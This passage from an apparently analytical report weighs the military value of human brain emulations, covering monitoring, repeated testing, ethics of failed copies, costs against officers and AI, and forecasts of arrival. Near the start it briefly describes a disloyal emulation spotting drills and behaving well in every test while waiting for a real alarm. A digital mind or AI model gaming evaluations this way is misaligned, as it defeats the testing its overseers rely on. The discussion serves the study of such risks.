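Operators could watch an emulation far more closely than they could watch a human, because they could record every word it produced and every spike in its model brain. Linssen and Koene worry that this would make its thoughts and memories comparatively easy to read. But they acknowledge that nobody can yet decode spikes into meaning in general, so for now a full recording of a disloyal emulation would not reveal its intentions.

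The American rules also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two qualified people must be present, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Two copies of one emulation would not provide this protection, because they would share blind spots and perhaps grievances, so the second person would have to be a human.

### How much would restarts and repeated testing help?

Regular restarts from a saved state would limit mental decline as well as changes of loyalty. They would be especially useful if the update rules were slightly wrong, because the emulation would be at its best soon after the scan and get worse as it learned. But restarts could not fix a fault already in the saved state.

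Saved states also make it possible to test the same mind many times. The tests would have to use different situations, since an identical situation would tend to produce much the same answer. If the true chance of failure in each test is p, the chance of passing N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this at 5% gives a rule of thumb that statisticians use:

p ≈ 3 ÷ N

If an emulation passes 300 tests without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that an emulated warning officer fails less than once in 10,000 alarms, the owner would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At ten subjective minutes each, the tests would take 5,000 subjective hours. On one machine running at human speed, they would take about seven months and cost about $400 million. At a fortieth of human speed, they would take about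 23 years.

The emulation could not remember earlier tests after a restart, but if it was intelligent and knew about saved states, it might also realise that almost every alarm was a drill. The test results would still be a good guide to how it would respond to a real alarm that looked exactly like the drills. But if the real alarm looked different in any way, a disloyal emulation could behave well in every drill and wait for the real one.

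### What would a good test look like?

Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation both as a network and as a person. The network tests compare the emulation's activity with measurements from real brains, looking at how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly cells fire together and how the network responds to a stimulus.

Most of the tests of the person come from psychology. The N-back test, for example, measures working memory by having the subject watch a series of letters and respond when one matches the letter shown N steps earlier. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the subject has to notice from feedback that the rule for sorting cards has changed, a skill similar to the one that sleepless volunteers lost in Washington State's experiment. Linssen and Koene would add questions about personal memories and aptitude tests in the person's own field.

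An emulation's test scores should closely match the original person's, even where those were low. An emulation of somebody with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. A military should therefore test its specialist on many days before death, to learn how much the scores normally vary. It should also expect some false alarms. If an accurate emulation took 50 unrelated tests, two or three of its scores would probably fall outside the original's usual range (the middle 95% of scores) just by chance.

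Researchers need to check the tests they give an emulation. A reliable test gives consistent results, which researchers can check by comparing scores on its two halves. A valid test measures what it is supposed to, so its scores should predict performance in real work and agree with scores on other tests of the same ability. Linssen and Koene also suggest running the emulation with different settings. If shortening the simulation's time step changes the emulation's scores, the original step was probably too long.

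Both kinds of test are necessary because behaviour can be misleading. A National Academies publication describes army commanders who took four-hour naps in a corner of their noisy operations centre and woke up feeling no better. They looked asleep, but probably kept waking too briefly for anyone to notice without recording their brain waves. An emulation could likewise lie still with its simulated eyes closed every night and never get the benefits of sleep.

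Linssen and Koene conclude that even a comprehensive set of tests would be "necessary, but not sufficient". Nobody has agreed on a standard set. Some faults would also take too long to find. The only direct way to show that an emulation stays sane for a year is to run it for a subjective year, which costs about $700 million at human speed.

A military cannot rely on an emulation whose quality it cannot measure. Suppose half of all emulations are sound and half have poor judgement, and no test can tell them apart. A commander would have to distrust them all, check everything they did and keep them away from dangerous decisions. Improving the emulations would not change this until the tests improved too. For work that can be checked, though, the results would soon show which emulations were worth keeping.

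### What happens to the versions that fail?

Developers usually improve software by running it, seeing what breaks and trying again, but with human emulations every failed version might be a suffering person. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes the cautious rule of assuming that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it came from, and treating it accordingly. The rule also applies to animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg argues that pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is. Researchers would therefore have obligations during the years of animal work before a human emulation. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

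Failed human emulations are a harder problem because they might have rights and still have lives not worth living, or be unable to express what they want. Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same condition die, it would also be wrong to switch off the emulation. Developers could end up with "a large number of emulation 'patients'" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) who use a lot of resources, teach the developers nothing and have no realistic hope of a cure.

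Keeping ten impaired early emulations running at human speed would cost $7 billion a year and use 1% of the world's AI computing if each needed 40,000 chips. A state with only that share would have no computing left for a working emulation. Pausing the patients would cost less than $1 million a year each in storage. Pausing may be the humane choice if a cure is likely, but never restarting a patient would in effect be killing them.

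The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes creating such minds at all. He compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists have engineered to have mental deficits for the sake of research. No ethics committee would approve that, and the machines would have no political representatives to object for them. A military could reply that an adult volunteer, unlike an infant, can agree in advance to be scanned and to have any badly damaged version deleted. This is a good reply if the emulation is the same person as the volunteer. If it is a new person, it has agreed to nothing. Even the volunteer could not know in advance what an unnatural mental disorder would feel like.

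A ruthless state could ignore all of this and experiment faster. Chomanski argues that institutions are the main protection for emulations, and that competing institutions would protect them better than a single central one. A secret military programme has one owner, no outside inspectors and a strong reason to keep trying, so it is among the worst places for a damaged mind. A state that accepted Sandberg's rule could not rely on trial and error with human minds. It would have to get the model nearly right in animals first, and some of the faults that matter most for human work would not show there.

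## Which military work would justify an emulation over a human expert or an AI system?

Probably very little military work would justify using an emulation. An emulation is worth only what it adds over the best substitute, which for most military work is a living expert who uses AI. The main exceptions are jobs that need the mind of a particular person who is dead or dying.

Suppose an emulated analyst writes reports worth $50,000 an hour and costs $40,000 an hour to run. That looks like a gain of $10,000 an hour. But if a living analyst could write equally good reports for $200 an hour, the military would be $39,800 an hour worse off with the emulation. An emulation is worth running only when:

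value of its work − value of the substitute's work > its cost − the substitute's cost

### What does a useful hour cost?

An emulation may be slow, do poor work or be unfit to work for part of the day, so an hour of running it may yield much less than an hour of good work:

cost per useful hour = hourly running cost ÷ (speed × quality × share of time usable)

Speed is relative to a human. Quality is the value of the emulation's work as a fraction of what the healthy original would have produced in the same subjective time. At $40,000 an hour, the central estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sum gives:

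| Emulation | Speed | Quality | Share of time usable | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, five times human speed | 5 | 1 | 1 | $8,000 |
| Healthy, human speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Half quality, usable half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $160,000 |
| Healthy, a fortieth of human speed | 0.025 | 1 | 1 | $1.6 million |

All these figures double if the emulation needs 40,000 chips instead of 20,000, which seems likely for an early one. The $8,000 figure is also optimistic, because 20,000 chips would probably run the emulation at only about twice human speed. A healthy emulation that slept eight hours in every 24 would cost $60,000 per useful hour, unless its operators kept restarting it from a rested state.

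The sum leaves out the cost of creating the emulation. If that came to $5 billion and the emulation ran continuously for ten years, it would add about $57,000 per hour, more than the computing costs.

The sum can also be badly misleading about quality, because it treats half-quality work as half as valuable. This is reasonable when a bad answer only wastes time, but not when it does harm. Suppose a right answer is worth V, a wrong one does H worth of damage, and the emulation is right a fraction q of the time. Then:

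average value of an answer = qV − (1 − q)H

This is positive only if q is greater than H ÷ (V + H). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the emulation must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using, even if it costs nothing to run. With that ratio, an emulation that was right 85% of the time would do more harm than good, though it would look nearly as good as a healthy expert in the calculation. The calculation is most reliable for jobs whose results are easily checked, such as codebreaking.

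### Wages and warplanes

The memo puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour, so an emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same work. Military pay gives a similar result. The Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates* for fiscal year 2027 put the yearly cost of a US Army colonel at $314,668 and of a four-star general at $359,843, or about $151 and $172 an hour over the government's standard year of 2,087 working hours. Computing for one emulation would cost about $350 million a year, as much as nearly a thousand four-star generals. The rates don't cover every cost of employing an officer, but even at double the rates, an officer would cost far less than an emulation.

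But militaries often pay more than $40,000 an hour for a machine. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Reimbursable Rates* list what one part of the department charges another for an hour of flying:

| Aircraft | Role | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A | Fighter | $18,600 |
| E-3G | Airborne radar and control | $38,319 |
| C-5M | Heavy transport | $41,976 |
| F-22A | Fighter | $55,051 |
| B-2A | Stealth bomber | $96,949 |
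| E-4B | Flying command post for a nuclear war | $178,924 |

An hour of emulation costs about the same as an hour of flying an E-3G radar plane, and less than a quarter as much as an hour in the E-4B. But aircraft spend most of their time on the ground, so hourly rates understate how much more an emulation could cost over a year. An E-3G that flew for 500 hours a year would cost about $19 million at this rate, while an emulation that ran all year would cost $350 million. The hourly rates also make the emulation look relatively more expensive than it is, because they leave out the purchase price of the aircraft, whereas the price of renting chips includes the hardware.

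High cost alone doesn't rule an emulation out. The United States pays for the E-4B, an airborne command post, because its command posts on the ground might not survive a nuclear attack and no cheaper aircraft does the same job. Hanson expects people to create emulations mostly for jobs worth a few times the cost of the hardware, which at early prices means roughly a billion dollars a year. Some military jobs may be worth that much, but replacing the person who does one with the next best person would very rarely lose a billion dollars a year.

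An emulation no faster than its living original would add almost nothing. An emulated engineer would have the same ideas at the same rate, but for about $40,000 an hour instead of $200. The scan would also kill the original, so a state that scanned a healthy engineer would lose that worker. According to the memo, there is little prospect of a scanning method that people could survive. MRI is far too coarse to show synapses, and the best optical methods reach only about a millimetre into living brain.

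Replacing an engineer with an emulation makes sense only if the engineer is already dead, is too ill to work, or is needed in two places at once. In the last case, the state would have to run two emulations, because the original engineer would no longer be there to do one of the jobs.

Speed would help more, because an emulated engineer running at five times human speed could do a year's thinking in about ten weeks. Five living engineers would cost only $1,000 an hour, but they might not finish in ten weeks, because some problems require one person to follow a long chain of thought. A state in a hurry might pay for the extra speed, but it would need an emulation that was both healthy and fast, and the first ones are unlikely to be both.

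### Which defects matter for which jobs?

The table compares six kinds of military work. The ratings are inferences from the costs above and the evidence on impaired minds. None of the sources rates military jobs this way.

| Work | Best substitute | Fatal defects | Tolerable defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield decisions | Officers with AI tools | Slowness, damaged mind | High cost, unreliable copying |
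| Planning and intelligence analysis | Staff and analysts with AI tools | High cost | Mild slowness, some mental damage if people check the work, unreliable copying |
| Weapons research | Living engineers with AI tools | Extreme slowness, inability to learn | High cost, mild slowness, some errors if tests catch them, lack of extra copies |
| Keeping an irreplaceable expert's skills | Apprentices and records | Loss of the relevant skills, no way to save and restart | High hourly cost, slowness |
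| Learning what a scanned person knew | Documents, informants and surveillance | Missing or false memories | Slowness, high hourly cost, inability to learn, lack of extra copies |
| Predicting a leader's choices | Human profilers and chatbots | Changed personality, no way to save and restart | High hourly cost, mild slowness |

### Battlefield decisions and planning

Machines already make the fastest decisions on the battlefield. *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025) collects essays on how soldiers and technology work together. In one foreword, the historian Lawrence Freedman gives the example of missile defence, where only a computer can work out in time where a missile is heading and which interceptors could stop it. He thinks AI is excellent at narrow problems like this, where it has plenty of information. But many military problems are broader, such as deciding which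 of several units should get scarce ammunition.

The officer who already has the job is well suited to these broader problems, as an emulation might also seem to be. In the other foreword, General James Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, wants machines to take over risk and routine work so that humans can concentrate on judgement, command and decisions about lethal force. An emulated officer would have to do some of that human work, usually more slowly. At a fortieth of human speed, it would need more than three hours to make a decision that takes a commander five minutes.

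Early emulations would be more likely to delay a military decision than to rush it. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, argues that digitised minds could make military decisions faster than humans, which would leave less time for deliberation, make it harder to say who was responsible and increase the risk of escalation. This is a reasonable worry about mature emulations.

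An enemy could also cut an emulation off from the battle by jamming its communications, because a machine of 20,000 chips has to sit in a data centre. Freedman points to the effort that both sides in Ukraine put into this kind of electronic warfare. When digital systems fail, soldiers have to fall back on older skills, which an officer at the front can still use.

Cost matters little in a short battle. A hundred hours of an emulated commander would cost $4 million, about the price of a couple of cruise missiles, and one copy would be enough. But poor judgement could lose far more than the computing costs, so mental damage would rule out an emulation for this job just as slowness would.

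Planning and intelligence analysis allow more time. An emulated analyst working at half speed could still finish a study of an enemy's ports before a campaign began, and colleagues could correct some of the mistakes. But the high cost of emulations rules them out for this work, because there are so many substitutes. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for analysing data and finding targets, had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). These figures show that commanders can easily get AI tools, but they don't measure how much the tools improve commanders' decisions.

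Freedman argues that machines can show how to fight a war but not why, and that they cannot decide what counts as victory or negotiate an alliance. Even if that remains true, it is a reason to keep politicians and diplomats in charge, and it supports emulating them only if there are too few living ones.

### Weapons research and irreplaceable experts

Weapons research could justify the cost of a very expensive emulation. Suppose a submarine programme spends $2 billion a year, and an emulated designer finds a flaw early enough to save six months. That would save about $1 billion, while a year of computing for the designer costs $350 million to $700 million. The team could test the designer's proposals before building anything, so some errors would be tolerable.

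Half speed might be tolerable too, but at a fortieth of human speed an eight-hour working day would take 13 days, and the rest of the team would have moved on from the drawings the designer was still reviewing. An emulation that couldn't form lasting memories would be no better, since it couldn't remember what the team had changed. Most importantly, a living engineer might have found the same flaw, so an emulated designer is worth the money only if the designer knew or could do something that nobody alive can match.

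Weapons programs sometimes lose expertise they still need. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more Fogbank, a classified material used in one of its submarine-launched nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the people who knew how to make it had retired or left. Relearning the process cost $69 million and delayed the refurbished warheads by about a year.

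The $69 million would pay for only about ten weeks of running an emulated expert, without covering the scan, although this job seems ideal for one. The expert might not have known the answer anyway, because the original workers apparently didn't know that the material depended on an impurity. Modern purification removed that impurity, which is partly why early attempts to restart production went wrong.

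Preventing the loss of an expert's skills is much cheaper than emulating the expert. Paying an expert and two apprentices $200 an hour each for five years would cost about $6 million, which is less than the cost of a week of emulation. A military that expects an expert to retire should train apprentices instead.

Emulation becomes more attractive when the expert dies unexpectedly and leaves no successor, but somebody preserved the brain in time. The military might then need only an occasional consultation. Ten hours a month at human speed would cost $4.8 million a year, provided the operators could save the emulation and lend its chips to others between sessions. If they couldn't save it reliably, they would have to run it continuously, at $350 million a year.

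The obvious alternative to emulating a dead expert would be an AI system trained on the expert's papers. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes companies that build virtual versions of dead people from their writings and other media so that relatives can talk to them, and suggests that the idea has other uses. A weapons laboratory could do the same with a designer's notebooks and emails for a tiny fraction of the price of a scan. A good emulation would have the advantage on anything the designer never recorded, because the AI system could only try to infer it.

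### Learning what a scanned person knew

Emulations would have the same advantage for recovering secrets. An intelligence service might want to know where a dead commander hid weapons, or which officials a dead spymaster had recruited. The running costs would be small, because the service would need answers to only a few questions. A ten-minute conversation would cost about $7,000 at human speed. At 1/120 of human speed, it would take 20 hours and cost $800,000, which is still a small sum for identifying a traitor. Even a frozen emulation might be enough.

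The scan is the expensive part. It would cost at least a billion dollars, and probably several, before anyone could question the emulation. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain would take two to four months, even with huge numbers of microscopes and superintelligent AI. By then a mobile missile launcher would have moved and an enemy would have changed its codes, so an emulation would be more useful for information that stays current longer, such as the location of a buried bunker or possibly the identity of a well-placed traitor.

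False memories would be the most serious defect. A damaged emulation could sincerely describe a bunker that doesn't exist. The service could check for the bunker by satellite or by drilling, but it couldn't easily check an accusation of treason, and a false one might ruin an innocent official.

The service would also need a fresh brain, because brain tissue starts to deteriorate soon after the blood supply stops. This might tempt a state to scan a prisoner. The laws of war forbid killing prisoners and mutilating the dead, so the only lawful subjects would probably be volunteers, such as dying defectors. Willing defectors can answer questions while alive, so an emulation would be useful mainly for questions that nobody thought to ask before the defector died.

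### Predicting a leader's choices

The CIA already uses a substitute for an emulated leader. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) describes a tool that lets the agency's analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The tool supports analysts' older work of building profiles of leaders from public information and spies' reports. The article gives no figures on how often the virtual leaders' predictions are correct.

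A faithful emulation of a leader should predict the leader's choices better than a chatbot, since it would have the leader's private memories and habits of mind. But an agency can scan only a dead leader, whose choices no longer matter. It could scan a leader's dead former adviser, but the adviser's guesses might be no better than a good defector's. A stolen emulation of an enemy commander would be much more useful if the enemy still relied on that commander.

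Even then, one run would predict little, because the same mind might choose differently another time. The agency would have to present the same crisis many times, with small variations. A hundred one-hour runs at human speed would cost $4 million. If the emulated commander attacked in 30 of them, a simple calculation would put the emulation's true chance of attacking between about 21% and 39%. That estimate would be valuable to a president deciding whether to call a bluff.

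This use, however, requires reliable restarts and an emulation whose personality closely matches the original's. An emulation slightly more reckless than the original would mislead the agency in every run, and more runs would only make the agency more confident in the wrong answer. Slowness would be easier to tolerate in peacetime. At a fortieth of human speed, the hundred runs would take about five and a half months on one machine.

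### Emulations against the AI of late 2026

AI is an emulation's strongest competitor for jobs that don't depend on a particular person. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each, according to the memo. At $2 per chip-hour, each instance costs $16 to $32 an hour, much less than a colonel costs. If models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips or more, the same hardware would run about 200 instances.

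These figures probably understate the advantage of AI, because one instance usually answers many users at the same time.

The memo also compares the price of writing a 2,000-word document. An AI model would need about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which cost a few cents. An emulation would take several hours at $40,000 an hour, or roughly a million times as much. This exaggerates the difference, since an AI agent doing serious analysis reads and reasons much more than it writes. Even with a thousand times as many tokens, though, the agent would cost less than $100, compared with $120,000 for three hours of an emulated analyst.

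Militaries are building their organisations around AI. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technologists who worked beside staff at US Transportation Command during the Iran war and built dozens of applications, some of them AI bots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. AI agents are also moving into targeting, although *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports that people still have concerns about the agents' power and how to govern them.

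A human emulation would have to compete with the AI of its own time, which will presumably be much better than today's. Max Schons, quoted in the memo, optimistically puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s, and thinks it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Hanson assumed in his forecast that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, so emulated workers would be in high demand for a long time. The abilities of AI in 2026 already make that assumption very doubtful.

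Emulations might become much cheaper through distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system. The memo cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match the brain's useful mental work. About 15 H100 GPUs can do that many, so in principle the hourly cost could fall from $40,000 to about $30, which would make an emulated colonel cheaper than a human one.

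But nobody knows whether distillation could get close to this. According to the memo, distillation might capture a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but probably couldn't capture how their beliefs change over months or years. Producing the training data might require running the original emulation for years. The distilled model would also be closer to a simulation than an emulation, and it might lose the rare memories that made the person worth scanning. Purpose-built AI would probably remain even cheaper, according to the memo, because much of what a brain does is irrelevant to abstract thinking.

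### When might emulations still matter?

The memo lists four things that might set an emulation apart from an AI system. The emulation is a specific person with that person's expertise, it has human values from the start, its mental abilities have known limits, and people may trust it for social or political reasons. The memo rejects the last two because engineers could more easily design an AI system with predictable limits than get those limits by emulating a brain, and because people who want human oversight can ask living humans to provide it.

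Emulations would be most promising if governments agreed to stop building more capable AI, because a state might then turn to them for the extra thinking it could no longer get from better models. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way nothing cheaper could. It then gives a 10% chance that geopolitics would permit a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. Both numbers are guesses, and they concern safety rather than military advantage, which a state might pursue with emulated weapons designers even if they made the world more dangerous.

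Existing AI would remain after a halt, so unless the agreement also banned its use, emulations would still have to compete with models that cost $16 to $32 an hour. If the agreement were enforced by monitoring large computing clusters, the monitoring would also detect a cluster running an emulation, and rivals might suspect that it was secretly training AI.

A halt would also make emulations harder to build, because the memo expects much of the work on update rules to need AI close to human level or better. Suppose a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month and lasts L months on average. Its chance of surviving the T months needed to build an emulation is then:

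chance of surviving = e^(−T/L)

The memo assumes that building an emulation takes about 12 months with very advanced AI. A halt that lasts five years on average would have an 82% chance of lasting long enough to finish the work. If weaker AI meant the work took ten years, the chance would fall to about 14%. A halt would therefore favor emulations most if it came late enough for AI to help build them but early enough that AI couldn't do their jobs. This period might be short or might never exist.

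Distrust of AI is a weaker reason to build emulations. A commander may reasonably refuse to let an AI system choose targets, and Freedman notes that users often prefer a reliable system to a more impressive one, but the memo argues that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. Developers put great effort into training and testing AI systems, and can see more of what happens inside them than inside an emulation. Even a perfect emulation of an honest person might not stay trustworthy, given how strange its circumstances would be.

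The memo's point about visibility is less convincing than the rest, since operators could inspect an emulation just as closely. But a commander who distrusts AI already has a better alternative in a living officer. Emulations would help only if trustworthy officers were scarce, and a state that could run seven to twenty of them would do little to relieve a shortage.

That leaves work that only a particular human mind can do, such as that of the dead designer or the dead spymaster. The memo accepts that any good case for emulations has to rest on something like this. A state might also want a trusted leader's judgement to survive an attack. Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An emulation could answer questions that the letters didn't cover, but after a nuclear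 war it would need a working data centre, tens of megawatts of power and a link to the submarine. Scanning would also kill a sitting prime minister, so the emulation could only be of a former one, with no clear authority to give the order.

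## How long after the first working emulation would emulations become a strategic asset?

Emulations could become a strategic asset anywhere from a few weeks to several decades after the first one works, depending mainly on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. If it is computing power, the first emulation would take up the biggest machine anybody could afford, and emulations would stay scarce until computing became much cheaper. But if the computers are ready and the last step is a discovery in neuroscience, a state might run thousands of emulations soon after the first.

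### A model of when emulation arrives

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely each of these cases is. A Monte Carlo model picks values for the uncertain quantities at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. In each of them, emulation needs enough computing, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model, so:

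arrival date = the latest of the dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience

The computing date is when a given budget buys enough computing to run one emulation at human speed. To estimate it, Sandberg draws a level of detail from a distribution centred on electrophysiology (level 5 on the roadmap's scale), with a standard deviation of one level, and picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He assumes the price of computing follows its historical trend along a curve that eventually levels off.

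The other dates are closer to pure guesses. Serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten. Work on the neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years, because nobody can tell how long an open-ended scientific problem will take until they have learned a lot about it.

Sandberg also tried an older set of computer prices and a plain exponential trend that never levels off. The dates below cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives:

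| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Technology that arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older computer prices | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | Computing 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Plain exponential trend | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | Usually computing |

In the main version, only 2.4% of arrivals come before 2040, and in 20% of scenarios computers never become good enough. With the older prices, that share rises to 51%. Sandberg says readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. He also assumes that neuroscience can be made to work eventually. Another reason for caution is that a different set of historical prices makes neuroscience the most common obstacle, as the table shows.

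### Overshoot

The model is more useful for showing how cheap the first emulations would be. Sandberg measures this by overshoot, the number of emulations that one million dollars can run at the moment emulation first works:

overshoot = computing power that $1 million buys ÷ computing power one emulation needs

He chose $1 million because an emulation at about that price starts to compete with human workers. If computing arrives last, the first project can only just afford one emulation with its whole budget. A $1 million project would then have an overshoot of 1, and a $1 billion project an overshoot of 0.001. The overshoot can't exceed 1 in these cases, because the smallest budget in the model is $1 million.

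If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, computers keep improving in the meantime, and the overshoot has no such ceiling. Sandberg's results are most concentrated at overshoots below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion, and the top tenth reaches 10¹⁶, which is more than a million emulations for every person alive, for $1 million. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take these extremes, which occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has improved enormously. An owner could also use a large overshoot to run fewer emulations much faster, as far as the hardware allowed.

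Energy use follows a similar pattern. In most scenarios, the first emulation uses far more power than the brain's 20 watts, and in some it uses more than the world's entire electricity production. Energy is most likely to be an obstacle when emulation comes early and computing is the last technology to arrive. When neuroscience arrives late, emulations may need very little power. After about 2050, however, many of the projected computers come close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

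E = kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Efficiency would then have to improve more slowly, unless engineers built computers that avoid erasing information. Sandberg doesn't include the price of electricity in the budget, and he samples the energy scenarios independently of the computing ones. Cheap computing and efficient computing usually go together, so his results probably include too many unlikely combinations of the two.

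### How the forecast looks in 2026

Sandberg's dates are now mainly of historical interest. The biggest change is that enough computing power may already exist. A $600 million supercomputer like El Capitan could in theory hold one emulation at roughly level 5. That is an overshoot of about 0.0017, near the bottom of the range for cases where computing comes last. Nobody can yet scan a human brain or work out its update rules, so if level 5 is detailed enough, one of those two abilities will arrive last, rather than computing.

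Neuroscience is the more likely of the two to arrive last. It seems more likely to do so than Sandberg's 35% suggests, because Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings of their activity stay far from complete. Computing could still be the obstacle if emulations need much finer detail, but in Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to be feasible at all if it needs a full account of the brain's proteins (level 7). Emulation would therefore be possible but long delayed by computing only within a fairly narrow range of detail.

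Sandberg also assumed that memory would be big enough many years before processors were fast enough, so he counted only processing power. He pointed out that a project could therefore succeed earlier if it ran its emulation slowly. Because memory now looks like the tighter limit, running the emulation slowly would bring the date forward much less than he thought.

Max Schons expects a human emulation by the late 2040s or 20 to 50 years after that. In the Asimov Press essay, he expects an accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. He expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, or perhaps ten years later, for about $1 billion. These forecasts depend on the small-animal emulations working first and on generous funding.

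The forecasts are also for a generic brain. Schons expects builders to combine data from many people, because no one person will provide enough, so the first human emulation would probably not have any particular person's memories. A military that wanted to emulate a specific person, such as a dead submarine designer, would have to wait longer.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up brain emulation research as much as people hope. The work consists of dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can't go faster than the chemistry allows. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could make human emulation possible within a few months, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could save decades. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. AI systems that could plan experiments and analyse the results would add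 greatly to such a small field.

AI could therefore make a weak and costly first stage more likely. If it helped solve the neuroscience by the early 2030s, computers would have had only a few years to become cheaper. The first emulations would then cost nearly as much as today's estimates imply, unless AI also made computers improve faster by a similar amount.

### Costly curiosities or sudden abundance

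If computing power is the last requirement to be met, rivals get plenty of warning, because researchers could emulate small animals years before computers could handle a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the price of computing halved every two years, a human emulation would cost as much to run as the first mouse emulation did about 20 years earlier. A state willing to spend 100 times as much on the human emulation could cut the wait to about seven years, which is still long enough for a rival to notice and start its own programme.

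If neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades of little apparent progress, when governments had stopped watching the field. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk in which Sandberg and Carl Shulman made a similar argument about AI. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving until somebody has the right idea, and that person then has a "hardware overhang", meaning enough spare computing to run many copies immediately. Extra staff may not remove the obstacle sooner, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Sandberg notes that emulation could get stuck on neuroscience in the same way.

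Cheap computing would shorten the time needed to find out whether an emulated mind was damaged, though it would not repair the damage. At $8 an hour, the 5,000 hours of tests for an emulated warning officer would cost $40,000 instead of $400 million, and the owner could finish them in an hour by running 5,000 copies. The owner could also try many corrections to the model at once. Tests of whether an emulation stayed sane for years would still take a long time, unless it could run much faster than a human.

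Scanning could also arrive last, though Sandberg gives this only an 8% chance. There might then be plenty of computers but very few scanned people, so most of the first emulations would be copies of those few. A state would have many emulations but a narrow range of skills among them.

When emulations do start out expensive, the length of the costly stage depends on how quickly the price falls:

years needed = years for the cost to halve × log₂(size of the fall)

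A 100-fold fall takes about 6.6 halvings and a 10,000-fold fall takes about 13.3. Suppose the first emulation costs $80,000 an hour, the current estimate if it needs 40,000 chips:

| Rate of improvement | 100-fold fall, to $800 an hour | 400-fold fall, to $200 an hour | 10,000-fold fall, to $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost halves every three years | 20 years | 26 years | 40 years |
| Cost halves every two years | 13 years | 17 years | 27 years |
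| Cost halves every year | 7 years | 9 years | 13 years |
| Cost falls tenfold every year | 2 years | 2.6 years | 4 years |

The $200 column matters because that is roughly what a senior human expert costs. Halving every two or three years is a reasonable guess if only hardware improves. The faster rates would also need large improvements in the emulation software.

Costs can also fall this way before the first emulation exists. If the cost halves every two years, computing that costs $80,000 an hour in 2026 will cost about $40 an hour in 2048. If it halves every three years, the price will be about $500 an hour. An emulation that arrived when Schons expects could therefore be nearly as cheap as a human expert from the start, or cheaper, if level 5 is detailed enough.

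### Why an early start might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The table above shows how this could work. If a state went from 10 expensive emulations to 14 in a year, its rivals would have time to respond and everyone would have time to write laws, but they would not if it went from none to a million.

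Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, though they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on circumstances. If scanning came first, there would be more emulations at the beginning, and presumably more kinds of people among them. This fits poorly with the idea that a gradual start is safer.

They also think emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can stop others from stealing their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise international politics if they can't. Without that protection, a state's strength would depend on how many computers it could break into as well as how many it had built. Its rivals couldn't estimate its strength by counting data centres, and it might multiply its emulated workforce overnight. Each state would have a reason to seize computers before the others did.

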